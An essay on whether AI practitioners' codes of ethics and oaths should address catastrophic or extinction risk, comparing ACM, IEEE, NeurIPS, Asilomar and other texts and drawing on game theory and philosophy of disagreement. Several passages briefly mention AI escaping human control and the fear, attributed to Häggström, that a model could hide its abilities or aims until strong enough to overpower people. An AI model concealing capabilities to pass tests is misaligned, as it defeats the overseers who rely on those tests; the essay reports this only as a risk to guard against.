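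IEEE, the engineering society, has a shorter code. Members commit to putting the public's safety, health and welfare first and to promptly disclosing anything that might endanger the public. The code mentions intelligent systems only in a clause about helping society understand emerging technologies. An engineer worried about long-run risk could read the disclosure duty broadly, but the code has no rule like ACM's that an unpredictable system should be reassessed or not released. IEEE's separate guidance on autonomous systems is more openly hopeful. *AI for the Common Good?!* (Berendt, 2018) quotes the guidance's goal of developing systems "that will benefit society".

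NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, applies its code of ethics to submitted research. Authors must consider foreseeable ways their work could injure or kill people, and the conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Limiting the duty to foreseeable harm makes it easier to judge than ACM's, because reviewers can ask what a competent author would have anticipated. But it also makes the duty less useful for long-run risk, where researchers disagree about what anyone can foresee.

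### Rules that start from a lack of consensus

ACM's drafters looked for what the profession agreed on, but the Asilomar AI Principles include a rule based on disagreement. Under the heading "capability caution", they state that because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI capabilities. The principles came out of a 2017 conference in California organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks.

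The disagreement alone does not justify that rule. If researchers can't agree on how capable AI will become, that is equally a reason to avoid strong assumptions that it will keep improving, which the principle leaves out. A one-sided rule needs another premise, such as that being unprepared for a very capable system is worse than preparing for one that never arrives. The hopeful engineer may accept that premise for easy precautions, like testing a model for abilities nobody expects it to have, but may reject it for burdensome ones, like holding back a medical system for a year.

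The principle has held up as advice about forecasting. Researchers have since moved their forecasts earlier, so anyone who had planned around a firm ceiling on AI capability would have had to revise their plans. The principle is weaker as a professional duty because a professional society can't easily find out what its members assume. It also addresses how capable AI might become but not how dangerous, and someone could expect AI with no practical upper limit and welcome it.

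Another Asilomar principle explicitly covers catastrophic and existential risks and calls for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is roughly the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Two engineers who put the chance of extinction at 20% and 0.01% could therefore both sign the principle in good faith, though the first would want 2,000 times as much effort as the second.

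The principles also allow people to develop superintelligence, but only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals" and for the benefit of all humanity. Berendt points out that this wording does not specify whose ideals count or how people should negotiate when their ideals conflict. These are fair complaints about any appeal to the common good, but they are more serious here because shared ideals are the condition for building something that might be impossible to undo.

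Nine years later, the same institute, the Future of Life Institute, published the much stricter *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably. Capability caution recommends keeping an open mind when there is no consensus, but the declaration would halt development. People who want to build superintelligence would first have to persuade the doubters, which would be difficult while so many researchers still see a real chance of catastrophe.

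The declaration is more a set of demands on companies and governments than a professional code. Its 33 principles include off-switches for powerful systems, independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous AI whose controllability is not obvious, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. None of them tells an ordinary engineer to refuse to work on a superintelligence project. Signatories commit only to agreeing with "the spirit" of the principles.

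Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. A coalition like this can take a firm position on superintelligence because, unlike ACM and AAAI, it doesn't need to keep hopeful AI researchers as members.

### Three oaths and their authors' beliefs

Oaths written by sceptics of long-run AI risk mostly don't look very different from those written by people who worry about it, even though an oath's author is free to write for like-minded people.

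Etzioni, the sceptic behind the 2016 survey of AAAI fellows, published an oath for AI practitioners in TechCrunch in 2018, adapted from a modern version of the Hippocratic oath. People who take it promise to work for humanity's benefit while avoiding both excessive optimism and uninformed pessimism, to take particular care in matters of life and death, and to build AI that collaborates with people rather than supplanting them. The remark about pessimism may reflect his scepticism, but a pessimist who has studied the arguments could still take the oath. The promise not to supplant people would suit someone who fears losing control of AI as well as someone concerned about jobs.

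In *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* (2021), Nikolaos Siafakas, a professor of thoracic medicine at the University of Crete, argued that human-level AI could easily improve itself into superintelligence. He asked whether people would still be in control once they were no longer the smartest, and he wanted scientists to solve the problem of control before that happened. The first benefit he listed for an oath was greater awareness of the "potential lethal threats" of superintelligence.

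Suppose someone showed the two engineers this oath without the article around it. They would find ten promises:

- to make AI beneficial for humanity;
- to respect colleagues and share knowledge with them, so that AI is also safe for the human race;
- to consider the consequences of any action for humankind;
- to prevent corrupt practices, even at the risk of one's life, and declare conflicts of interest;
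- never to use AI to develop lethal weapons;
- never to engage in data poisoning, cyberwar and similar malpractice;
- to respect the environment;
- never to use AI for medical malpractice or malicious genetic changes;
- to use AI to understand the universe, and never to use that knowledge against life;
- to use AI to improve space travel and human life throughout the universe.

The oath's list of promises doesn't mention superintelligence. The phrase "safe for the human race" hints at it, but a sceptic could accept that without hesitation. The promise about weapons is the most likely to put engineers off, and it divides them by their views on military work rather than on long-run risk. Among engineers who are optimistic about AI, one at a defence company would have to refuse the oath, while a pacifist could swear it. ACM had deliberately avoided that split. The last two promises also assume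 that AI could do an enormous amount of good, so although the oath was written out of fear, it is in places more optimistic than ACM's code.

An engineer worried about long-run risk might have more trouble with the oath than a sceptic would. Sharing knowledge could speed up safety work, but it could also help a careless rival build a dangerous system sooner. The engineer also promises to make AI beneficial, but the oath has no provision for what to do if nobody yet knows how. The ACM code is a general computing code that never mentions superintelligence, but its clause 2.5 at least includes the possibility of not deploying a system. This is a more explicit reason to hold back than the oath contains, even though the oath's author wrote it because of superintelligence.

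Siafakas's fear explains why he wanted an oath, but very little of what he put in it. One likely reason is that he credits the Hippocratic Oath's long survival to its simple, universal values, a view that would discourage him from adding clauses about a particular technology. His beliefs show more clearly in the institutions he wanted alongside the oath, such as regulators with influence over funding and perhaps an international treaty that a world court would enforce. He also suggested that people who break the oath could lose the right to work in AI, a penalty that would require AI work to be licensed.

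The Oxford Oath was at first only a plan. The Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI) held a workshop on it in September 2025, according to OCTAI's *Looking Ahead* (2025), and has since published a draft with an open letter as its preamble. A group of Christian academics started the project after engineers in the industry had shown interest. OCTAI's *Methodology* describes a year of discussions among scientists, engineers, philosophers, ethicists and theologians, followed by revisions with people from industry. The group is still refining the wording. OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI* gives an undated count of 97 confirmed signatories.

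The drafters dealt with religious disagreement by letting swearers begin with either "In the presence of God" or "In the light of truth and my conscience" before making the same commitments. This works because the duties don't depend on the opening. It would be harder to do the same for beliefs about catastrophe, since someone who expects disaster may want different duties as well as a different opening.

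OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* uses the same wording about AI's future for everyone: "I will bring optimism and caution to my work." An engineer who puts the chance of human extinction at 20% could probably bring some optimism, but one who puts it at 90% would struggle to. The promise is also about attitude, so even a close colleague could not easily tell whether someone had kept it.

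The promise to make one's work "governable" comes closer to long-run risk. Taken seriously, it rules out building a system that people cannot control, without requiring any estimate of how likely that is. But the draft does not define the word, so two engineers could disagree about which projects it allows and both think they were keeping the promise. An engineer who believes that people can control any AI would consider every project governable, including some that an engineer who doubts anyone could control a superintelligence would have to stay away from.

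OCTAI's letter also acknowledges that practitioners make technical choices "amid uncertainty, with limited information and agency". Signatories promise to use wisdom in "giving voice to conscience" when it conflicts with the demands of their profession. This encourages worried engineers to speak up, but doesn't settle whether they should refuse the work. The phrase "reckless or irreversible harm", which the letter warns against, would describe extinction well, but it appears in a sentence about caring for the natural world.

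The drafters' beliefs are easier to see in the letter's statement that intelligence does not give artificial systems the same moral worth as humans. Someone as uncertain about AI consciousness as Anthropic could still sign, reasoning that consciousness might confer moral worth that intelligence alone does not. But they would probably notice that the wording favors a different view. OCTAI's text makes belief in God optional and avoids predicting catastrophe, yet it takes a position on how machines compare with people, which practitioners also dispute.

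The table compares the texts on the features that matter most to the two engineers.

| Text | Mentions catastrophe or superintelligence? | Assumes AI will be beneficial? | Main duty when the risk is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM code, 2018 | No | No, but members must serve the public good | Reassess the system in use or don't deploy it; report major risks |
| AAAI code, 2019 | No | As ACM | As ACM |
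| IEEE code | No | No | Disclose dangers to the public promptly |
| NeurIPS code | No | No | Consider foreseeable harms |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Yes | No, but they make benefit a condition | Avoid assuming firm limits on capability; plan according to expected impact |
| Etzioni's oath, 2018 | No | No; it warns against too much optimism | Take special care in matters of life and death |
| Siafakas's oath, 2021 | Only in the article around it | It assumes that practitioners can make it so | Consider the consequences for humankind |
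| Oxford Oath, draft | No | Partly; it asks for optimism and caution | Keep the work governable |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | Yes | Only if people keep control | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support |

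## The case for a code that takes no side on long-run risk

ACM, AAAI, IEEE and NeurIPS all have codes that never mention catastrophe. Someone who wanted to defend that silence as the right choice for a divided field could argue as follows:

1. A code coordinates what its members do, and it can do so without coordinating what they believe.
2. The most important duties follow on every forecast of AI's future. Members should report results honestly, run safety tests, not hide failures, and refuse to take part in fraud.
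3. A code that takes a side on the forecast loses the people who disagree with it.
4. The code should therefore take no side.

The argument for a code that takes no position on whether advanced AI will turn out well or badly doesn't assume that the risk is small. An engineer who worries about that risk could accept every step of the argument, and would lose a lot if more hopeful colleagues abandoned the code's clauses on testing.

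### Why an engineer needs to know what others will do

On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, in January 1986, Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, had good reason to stop the launch. The company built the shuttle's booster rockets, and its engineers had unanimously recommended against launching. The O-rings that sealed the boosters' segments seemed to erode more in the cold, and the morning would be close to freezing. The evidence was thin, since the company had done almost no testing below 40°F (4°C). Lund's boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund then approved the launch, and the shuttle exploded during lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

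*Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) uses this case to explain what a code is for. An engineer without a code can still refuse to approve something dangerous, but only as a private person. The employer can treat the objection as a defect, like a tendency to make errors, and hire someone without such qualms. If engineers share a rule that safety comes first, the objector can refuse as an engineer and expect colleagues to help. Luegenbiehl and Davis call a code a "contract between professionals", through which people who serve the same ideal protect each other from pressure to cut corners.

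Thiokol's engineers could have kept such a contract even if one saw the shuttle as the start of humanity's expansion into space and another saw it as a waste of money. Both would have wanted their colleagues to keep opposing a launch with doubtful seals. Similarly, AI engineers who are hopeful about AI's long-run future and those who are worried about it would both want their colleagues to refuse when a manager wants to hide a failed test.

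The contract depends on people keeping it, so it matters how many stop following the code. If engineers don't generally act as their code requires, Luegenbiehl and Davis consider it "a dead letter", and someone in Lund's position would have no professional reason to follow it.

### Agreement between people with different reasons

The philosopher John Rawls used "overlapping consensus" to mean the support that people with different outlooks can give to the same principles of justice. In an example from the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), Catholics might accept a conception of justice because of their natural law tradition, while secular humanists accept much the same conception for their own reasons.

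In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) describes "incompletely theorized agreements" about particular rules and cases, in which people accept a result and a modest reason for it without settling the deeper theory. They may agree that a 60 mph speed limit makes sense and applies to a certain driver without having much of a theory about punishment. Some may want to protect endangered species because they feel obligations to nature, and others because an obscure plant might one day yield a medicine.

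Sunstein's version fits AI better. He reads Rawls as mainly concerned with people who disagree about particulars but can agree on abstractions. The two engineers already agree on many abstractions, such as that AI should benefit people and that nobody should cause serious harm, but they disagree about what these require. Sunstein also recognises this kind of agreement, in which people accept a principle and leave its content open. For example, people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion.

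Engineers can all accept the principle "Avoid harm" in ACM's code and still disagree about whether a colleague worried about long-run risk may keep working. A rule that members must report a failed test to a named safety officer is more specific, like a speed limit. Sunstein (1995) observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people who disagree about an abstraction tend to move to something more particular. A drafting committee that can't agree on the meaning of "harm" could likewise write a clause about tests.

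People who value speed and safety differently would choose different speed limits, and they can accept a limit of 60 partly because an authority has already chosen it. Both engineers may likewise agree that a company should test a model before release, but the hopeful engineer may have a week in mind and the worried engineer six months. A clause requiring "adequate" testing would hide that disagreement, and the code's drafters would have to settle it if they wanted to specify a length of time.

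Two AI policy researchers, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, applied Sunstein's idea to their own field in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They proposed that people concerned with AI's present harms and people concerned with its long-term dangers should cooperate on selected policies, and they count codes of conduct as policies. They think such agreements are suitable when nobody can settle a dispute soon but people need to act anyway. Disagreement about long-run AI risk plausibly meets both conditions.

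One of their examples is a norm that researchers should take care when publishing work that others could misuse. People worried about criminals and disinformation can support this norm, and so can people worried about the open development of very advanced systems. Rules against AI-generated disinformation are another example, because a society that can't tell what is true will handle any danger badly, whether current or decades away.

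Stix and Maas also warn that a careless agreement of this kind may settle on a phrase like "ensure responsible AI development", which looks like agreement but doesn't tell anyone what to do. They recommend concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests. They regard even a good agreement as a stopgap. If people sign too early, they may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy.

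### A game for two engineers

Suppose a manager tells two engineers to skip a safety test, and each has to decide without knowing what the other will do. The illustrative numbers in the table represent everything each engineer cares about, including a safe product and a secure job, and higher is better.

| | The other engineer refuses | The other engineer complies |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer who refuses gets | 3 | 0 |
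| An engineer who complies gets | 2 | 1 |

If both refuse, the company runs the test and neither gets into trouble. If only one refuses, the company replaces that engineer and skips the test. The one who complied keeps the manager's favour but has helped to release an untested system.

An engineer does better by making the same choice as the other engineer. If the other refuses, refusing has a payoff of 3 and complying has a payoff of 2. If the other complies, complying has a payoff of 1 and refusing has a payoff of 0. If the other refuses with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 3*p* for refusing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for complying. Refusing is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half.

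An engineer who thinks there is only a 30% chance that the other will refuse should comply, since refusing is worth 0.9 and complying 1.3. If a code that both have accepted raises that chance to 80%, refusing is worth 2.4 and complying 1.8. The code makes refusing the better choice by giving each engineer grounds to expect the other to refuse, without changing any of the values in the table.

Two engineers can have the same numbers even if they disagree completely about AI's future. One is worried about AI and fears that a skipped test will let something dangerous through, while the other is hopeful and fears that an accident will delay cures.

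If the clause instead reads "do not train more capable systems", the worried engineer's numbers stay the same. The hopeful engineer thinks a general halt would delay a great deal of good, so mutual refusal is now worth only 1.5 to them. If the worried engineer refuses, the hopeful engineer gets 2 by training and 1.5 by refusing. If the worried engineer trains, the hopeful engineer gets 1 by training and 0 by refusing. The hopeful engineer therefore trains in either case, however much they trust the other to keep the pact. The worried engineer can predict this and trains too, since a lone refuser gets 0.

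Both end up with 1, but if both had refused, one would have received 3 and the other 1.5. Even the hopeful engineer would have preferred a halt that everyone observed over a race, but a code without penalties can't ensure that everyone observes it.

A penalty for breaking the pact could make it work. If the penalty were 0.6, the hopeful engineer would keep the pact whenever they were more than 80% sure that the other would too. But an even more hopeful engineer, who valued a general halt at 0.5, would rather have everyone train than have everyone stop, and would vote against the clause from the start.

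Developers who refuse unethical work alone can put their jobs at risk. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, report that developers have often approached them at conferences to ask whether to take that risk over work that seems unethical, such as a tool that discriminates against minorities. They define a social dilemma as a situation in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but doing so disadvantages individuals so much that they don't. Companies can face the same dilemma, because one that holds back alone may lose to its rivals. Strümke and colleagues think the companies' dilemma would disappear too if no company could find developers willing to do the unethical work.

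Their remedy is to make AI development a single profession, modelled on medicine, and to require a licence for anyone who develops medium- or high-risk systems. An employer would then gain little by firing an objector, because any replacement would follow the same code.

This makes sense for the skipped test. It works less well for a halt on more capable systems, because the replacement may be a hopeful engineer who sincerely believes that training them is right. Strümke and colleagues write about discrimination, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, not extinction, and their argument mostly assumes that developers would do the right thing if it didn't endanger their jobs.

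The threat of losing a licence could supply the missing penalty. But the licensing body would first have to decide that training more capable systems is wrong, which is the question a neutral code leaves open. Strümke and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the system, not developers alone, to agree on what is ethical, though they admit that nobody has set up a way to reach that agreement.

### Would taking a side drive members away?

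The prediction that a partisan code will lose support rests on evidence that is suggestive at best. Davis advises drafters to seek the support of two-thirds or three-quarters of members, or a consensus without strong objections, because a code that passes by one vote may be overturned when one person changes their mind. The American Medical Association replaced its 1903 code after nine years, the American Bar Association replaced its 1970 code after ten, and IEEE replaced its 1987 code after only three. Davis cites these as short-lived codes but doesn't explain what went wrong with each, so the examples don't show that taking sides was the cause.

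The 2024 AI Impacts survey gives a rough idea of which clauses could win the support of two-thirds or three-quarters of members. Researchers were so divided over the pace of progress, and over whether the chance of extinction is at least 10%, that a clause taking a side on either would fall far short. Support for giving safety research more priority was 72%, which is above two-thirds and just below three-quarters. People may vote on a binding clause differently from how they answer a survey, but the shortfalls on the two divided questions are large.

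Disputes over side issues can also end cooperation between professional societies. The joint committee that oversaw the software engineering code avoided licensing and lasted seven years. Its successor did a little work on licensing, and Davis recounts that ACM soon withdrew, citing its interests in that area. The new committee had to dissolve after just over a year. A clause on extinction could plausibly cause as much trouble as licensing did.

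In the same project, however, prominent software engineers predicted widespread opposition to provisions that members later approved by as much as 20 to 1. A committee that expects members to strongly oppose a clause on catastrophic risk should therefore check whether they would. Davis suggests that drafters set aside any provision that someone strongly objects to and return to it once they have a rough draft. That seems better than ruling out a clause on catastrophe at the start.

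Neutral codes can lose influence too. In 1947 all eight major American engineering organisations adopted or assented to a single code, and by 1955 it had the support of 82 national, state and local bodies. But some of them kept their own codes because the detailed provisions suited them better, and Luegenbiehl and Davis describe how they increasingly relied on those codes. The shared code slowly lost influence. Engineers worried about catastrophe might similarly continue to endorse an AI code that didn't mention it, but look elsewhere for guidance.

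The engineers solved this by dividing the shared code into principles, canons and guidelines, so that an organisation could adopt the principles without the rest. AI societies could similarly have everyone accept a baseline on testing and honesty, and let groups that wanted stricter commitments on catastrophic risk add them. The third premise would then apply only to the baseline, since nobody would have to leave over an optional part.

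### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some people want extinction left out of the discussion for a different reason. They think that stressing it does harm.

This view is related to a dispute between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms from existing systems, such as bias, disinformation and loss of privacy, while AI safety researchers mostly study what might happen once AI is capable enough to compete with people for control. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) calls the difference mostly one of emphasis but reports hostility between the groups.

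*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) traces much of the hostility between AI safety and AI ethics researchers to a factual disagreement. Safety researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers tend to think this is very unlikely or even impossible in the foreseeable future. Each side also has grievances. Some ethics researchers lost their jobs after raising concerns about algorithmic harms, often at companies that now invest heavily in safety work. Safety researchers complain that critics call them fearmongers instead of answering their arguments. Many people belong to neither group or agree with parts of both.

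Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and the falling sky* that the risk of extinction is a distraction. They say it makes headlines, so people give it disproportionate weight and neglect discrimination, invented facts, the displacement of creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy. Some of these harms fall hardest on people who are already disadvantaged. Many warnings about extinction come from technology leaders, who profit from AI and therefore have a conflict of interest when they lead the ethical debate.

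Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, a group that includes AI researchers at McGill University and Google, make a similar argument about limited attention in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics can't consider every risk at once. They support some research on extinction but don't want to make it a global priority. They also expect plenty of warning, because AI would still need people to supply its power and chips until the whole economy was automated. Researchers have since brought their forecasts forward, so there may be less time to react to a warning than the group assumed.

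Some AI practitioners have conflicts of interest, but these don't show which belief about long-run risk to distrust. An executive who warns of extinction may be advertising a powerful product, and one who dismisses the danger may be trying to avoid regulation. Many of the researchers who reported a substantial risk in surveys have no company to promote.

Researchers can test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms. Häggström explains that if the amount of attention were fixed, one field could gain only what the other lost. But concern about extinction could also make people more interested in AI's dangers generally, and some of that interest could extend to bias and privacy. Häggström describes two preliminary studies from 2023. Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of the year after two widely publicised open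 letters on extinction that spring. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first learned about AI safety concerns became more supportive of action on AI ethics problems.

Many other things happened in AI in 2023, so the first result doesn't show that the letters caused the increase. Häggström, who mostly sympathizes with AI safety, considers neither study conclusive. Still, the studies make it hard to be confident that the distraction is real.

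The worry is also weaker for a code than for newspapers. A clause on catastrophe might be only two sentences long, and members would still have to follow the clauses on privacy and discrimination. But it could take a drafting committee a lot of time, and it could conflict with other clauses. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on the open release of models, which might make it harder for an AI to escape human control but could also hinder efforts to make AI transparent and prevent monopolies. If a code contained both a duty of openness and a duty to withhold dangerous models, its drafters would have to decide which takes priority.

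Jecker and colleagues want people to take extinction seriously alongside other dangers and AI's possible benefits, which is an argument for a broader code, not a silent one. A defender of neutrality should also be careful with the distraction argument. A committee that leaves extinction out because its members disagree about it remains neutral, but one that leaves it out because other harms matter more has taken a side.

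The two groups also have enough in common to support a fairly demanding code. According to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI*, both want to address competitive pressure and weak accountability, and both believe technology companies usually don't take ethics seriously. A clause against hiding failed tests would serve both groups, whether the tests were for racial bias or the ability to deceive people.

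### Is silence really neutral?

A code with no rule about training more capable systems leaves members free to train them. Companies already want to do this, so the omission gives hopeful engineers who want to continue everything they need, but offers worried engineers only permission to quit.

Every code leaves some things out, and members don't usually treat an omission as approval. A pacifist can belong to ACM, for example, without endorsing the defence work that its code allows. A defender could add that a ban on training would also favour a side. Drafters can't write a code whose effects everyone will like equally, so they can only promise to keep their reasons neutral by not relying on any forecast when they choose the rules.

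That answers the charge of unfairness, but it won't reassure someone who expects the effects to include human extinction. The worried engineer may say that extinction, which a mistaken silence could allow, is far worse than the delay caused by a mistaken pause. Weighing that risk against the lives that earlier cures might save requires a judgement about expected harm, which a neutral code is meant to avoid.

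Drafters could at least state in the preamble that members disagree about whether anyone should build more capable systems, and that the lack of a rule isn't an endorsement of building them. They could also set a date for reopening the question, which would partly answer Stix and Maas's worry about ending a discussion too soon. Davis suggests a review every five or ten years, but AI forecasts have changed so fast that an AI code would probably need one sooner.

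Codes and oaths often commit people to "beneficial AI". Someone who believes that nobody can yet control advanced AI would find that hard to promise. The phrase also suggests that benefits will follow if practitioners try hard enough, which is one of the points they disagree about.

This is awkward for a defender who relies on a contract between professionals, because such a contract requires a shared ideal. Luegenbiehl and Davis suggest that engineers serve the ideal of efficiently making and maintaining safe and useful objects. If the AI profession's ideal is to create advanced AI that benefits everyone, a person who thinks nobody should create it has no place in the profession. Both engineers could share a more modest ideal, such as building systems that do what their makers claim and nothing dangerous.

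Even the standard engineering duty to "hold paramount" the public's safety may not be neutral. Luegenbiehl and Davis ask what "public" means. The duty is too weak if the word means everyone more or less equally, because few dangers threaten everyone at once, and too strong if it means anyone at all, because nobody could build an aeroplane or a tunnel without some risk to someone. Extinction would count as a danger to the public on either reading. The worried engineer could therefore argue that the clause already forbids the work, even though it doesn't mention AI. The hopeful engineer would reply that the danger is too improbable to count. The duty, like ACM's clause on harm, doesn't set a threshold for how probable a danger must be.

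For the worried engineer, the most important question may be whether to build a system at all, and agreement is least likely on that question. The second premise is true of the duties it lists, but it also includes the claim that they are the most important. An engineer who puts the risk at 20% might think that reporting honestly on a project matters much less than not having started it.

Sunstein's model helps little here because the two engineers disagree about the outcome itself. Judges who disagree about theory still have to decide who wins, and their agreement on that settles the case. A code that takes no side on long-run risk leaves the engineers' case undecided.

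Lund's situation shows that a widely accepted rule can be vague about a crucial decision. Luegenbiehl and Davis found that the main engineering codes didn't clearly settle whether Lund should have approved the launch. It wasn't obvious that the astronauts counted as "the public", since they worked for Thiokol's client. A 1954 code had required engineers to guard against dangers to life in any work they were responsible for, which would have made Lund's duty clear, but the later version omitted this rule. Luegenbiehl and Davis note that general wording makes a short code easier to approve because it hides disagreement about details. A longer code makes engineers less likely to discover such a disagreement when it could do harm.

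AI engineers could easily end up in that position. Suppose both engineers accept a duty to test models for dangerous abilities, and a model then fails. The worried engineer assumes that the project will stop, while the hopeful engineer assumes that the company will fix the problem and carry on. They agreed to run the test but not on what should happen if the model failed. Stix and Maas call agreements like this brittle, because nobody has worked out where they will break down.

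One solution is to agree in advance on what happens when a model fails a test. A clause could forbid members to help release a model that has failed a specified test, or to help train a more capable one, until the failed model passes. The hopeful engineer gives up fairly little by accepting this, because they expect the models to pass. The worried engineer gets a real limit on the work, and neither has to accept the other's forecast. Clauses like this could let a neutral code cover part of the decision to build.

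Conditional clauses only work if both engineers trust the test. Häggström describes the fear that an AI might hide its abilities or aims until it was strong enough to overpower people, and someone who takes that seriously won't be reassured when a model passes. The hopeful engineer may worry instead that an oversensitive test will hold up a harmless system for months. Their forecasts would influence where each wanted to set the threshold, so the drafters would have to negotiate it. Some engineers also believe that no test available today could justify building a more capable system, and a conditional clause would give them no reason to stop after a model had passed.

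## The case for letting beliefs about catastrophe shape the code

A clause that waits for a failed test does nothing for the worried engineer while the models keep passing. The case for a more demanding code runs as follows:

1. Professionals owe the public care in proportion to the probability and severity of the harm their work could do.
2. A large share of informed practitioners report a material chance of the worst possible harm.
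3. Disagreement about a risk does not make it negligible.
4. A code for AI practitioners must therefore contain duties that fit this risk.

People can accept this argument without sharing the worried engineer's estimate of 20%, because the third premise only rules out a profession treating that estimate as zero. The conclusion is also less specific than it looks, since duties that "fit" the risk could range from one extra test to a ban on the work.

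### What a competent professional owes

The first premise is close to existing law. In Edwards v National Coal Board, the English Court of Appeal had to decide whether a mine operator could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. It held that the greater the risk, the less the cost of removing it counts. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, calls this the key case on what is reasonably practicable. Employers answer only for hazards they could reasonably have foreseen.

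This is one form of a standard of care, the caution expected of a competent professional. A court asks what was reasonable in the circumstances, so a mine manager can't meet the standard just by feeling sure the roof would hold.

The severity of a possible harm sometimes matters more than its probability. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), health and safety rules often start from how bad an accident could be, particularly when nobody knows much about the hazard. HSE's example is the release of genetically modified organisms. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a similar principle for AI: the more severe and irreversible a failure would be, the stronger the evidence a researcher needs before claiming it won't happen.

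An AI developer could object that extinction is not a reasonably foreseeable hazard. The heads of several leading AI companies have signed a public warning about it, so no developer can say that the possibility never came up. But a reasonable person may hear a warning and still think it far-fetched, so the dispute becomes one about what practitioners are entitled to believe.

### Sincere belief and justified belief

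In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who sincerely believes something he has no right to believe. The man is about to send emigrants to sea in a ship that he knows is old and was never very well built. He has doubts but talks himself out of them, partly by refusing to suspect builders and contractors of dishonesty. By the time the ship sails, he honestly thinks it is safe. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

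Clifford holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner's sincerity is no defence, because he had stifled his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford adds that if the ship had arrived safely, the owner would still have been guilty, only "not found out" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2017).

A hopeful engineer who puts the risk at practically zero because the company's managers seem careful is in much the same position as the shipowner. A worried engineer who picked up the figure of 20% from friends and never examined the arguments fails Clifford's test too. Unfounded confidence can drown the passengers, while unfounded alarm keeps them in port. That delay still harms people who need to leave, just as delaying a cure harms people who are ill.

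A professional society can't enforce Clifford's rule directly, because no ethics committee can find out whether a member stifled a doubt, but it can judge conduct. A competent shipowner would have had the ship surveyed before it sailed. Whether the owner met the standard of care depends on whether he did this, not on how much he worried. In the same way, a code can require both engineers to test a model, record the results and let outsiders check them, whatever either engineer expects to find.

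The comparison helps less in deciding what counts as a proper survey. Navaie searched ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making capable systems pursue acceptable goals, for any independent check of each paper's main claim. None cited a replication, an outside audit or an attempt by outsiders to break the result, though nine discussed their limitations. Ten papers are a small sample, and Navaie classified them alone. Still, if outside checks are this rare, a professional society that defined reasonable care as whatever most practitioners already do would set a low standard.

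### When informed people disagree

The evidence supports the second premise fairly well. Half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment, and some prominent individuals give higher estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said 10–25%.

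Estimates also depend on how fast AI improves. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of AI experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 10% chance of happening by 2100 if progress to 2030 is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow, which is still high for an event of that size.

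The third premise needs more defence. A sceptic can point out that many equally qualified researchers put the risk near zero, and ask why the fears of their colleagues should count at all. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, asking what two "epistemic peers", people equally well placed to judge a question, should each believe after learning that they disagree.

In an example from David Christensen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should be about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the same "equal weight" view. Elga argues that if people could favour their own answers, they could come to think themselves better judges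 than their friends merely by noticing how often the friends disagreed with them.

Suppose the worried engineer puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, the hopeful engineer puts it at 0.01%, and each regards the other as a peer. If they adopt the simple average of their estimates, both end up at about 10%. If they use the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, both end up at about 0.45%. These results are far apart, but either method requires the hopeful engineer to raise their estimate at least 40-fold.

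Thomas Kelly defended a steadfast view of disagreement in 2005. He argued that when two peers disagree, their opinions cancel out and leave the evidence they started with, so a person who read that evidence correctly may keep their original belief. He also warned that treating a belief as evidence in addition to the facts it was based on counts those facts twice. This is a concern with surveys, because the answers of 1,000 researchers who read the same few arguments are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence.

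By 2010 Kelly had moved to a middle position, that both the evidence and peers' opinions count. In one of Kelly's examples, two people misread evidence that supports a probability of only 30%. One says 70%, the other says 90%, and they compromise on 80%. AI researchers could also be misreading the evidence and putting the risk too high or too low, and the median of their answers would not reveal the error.

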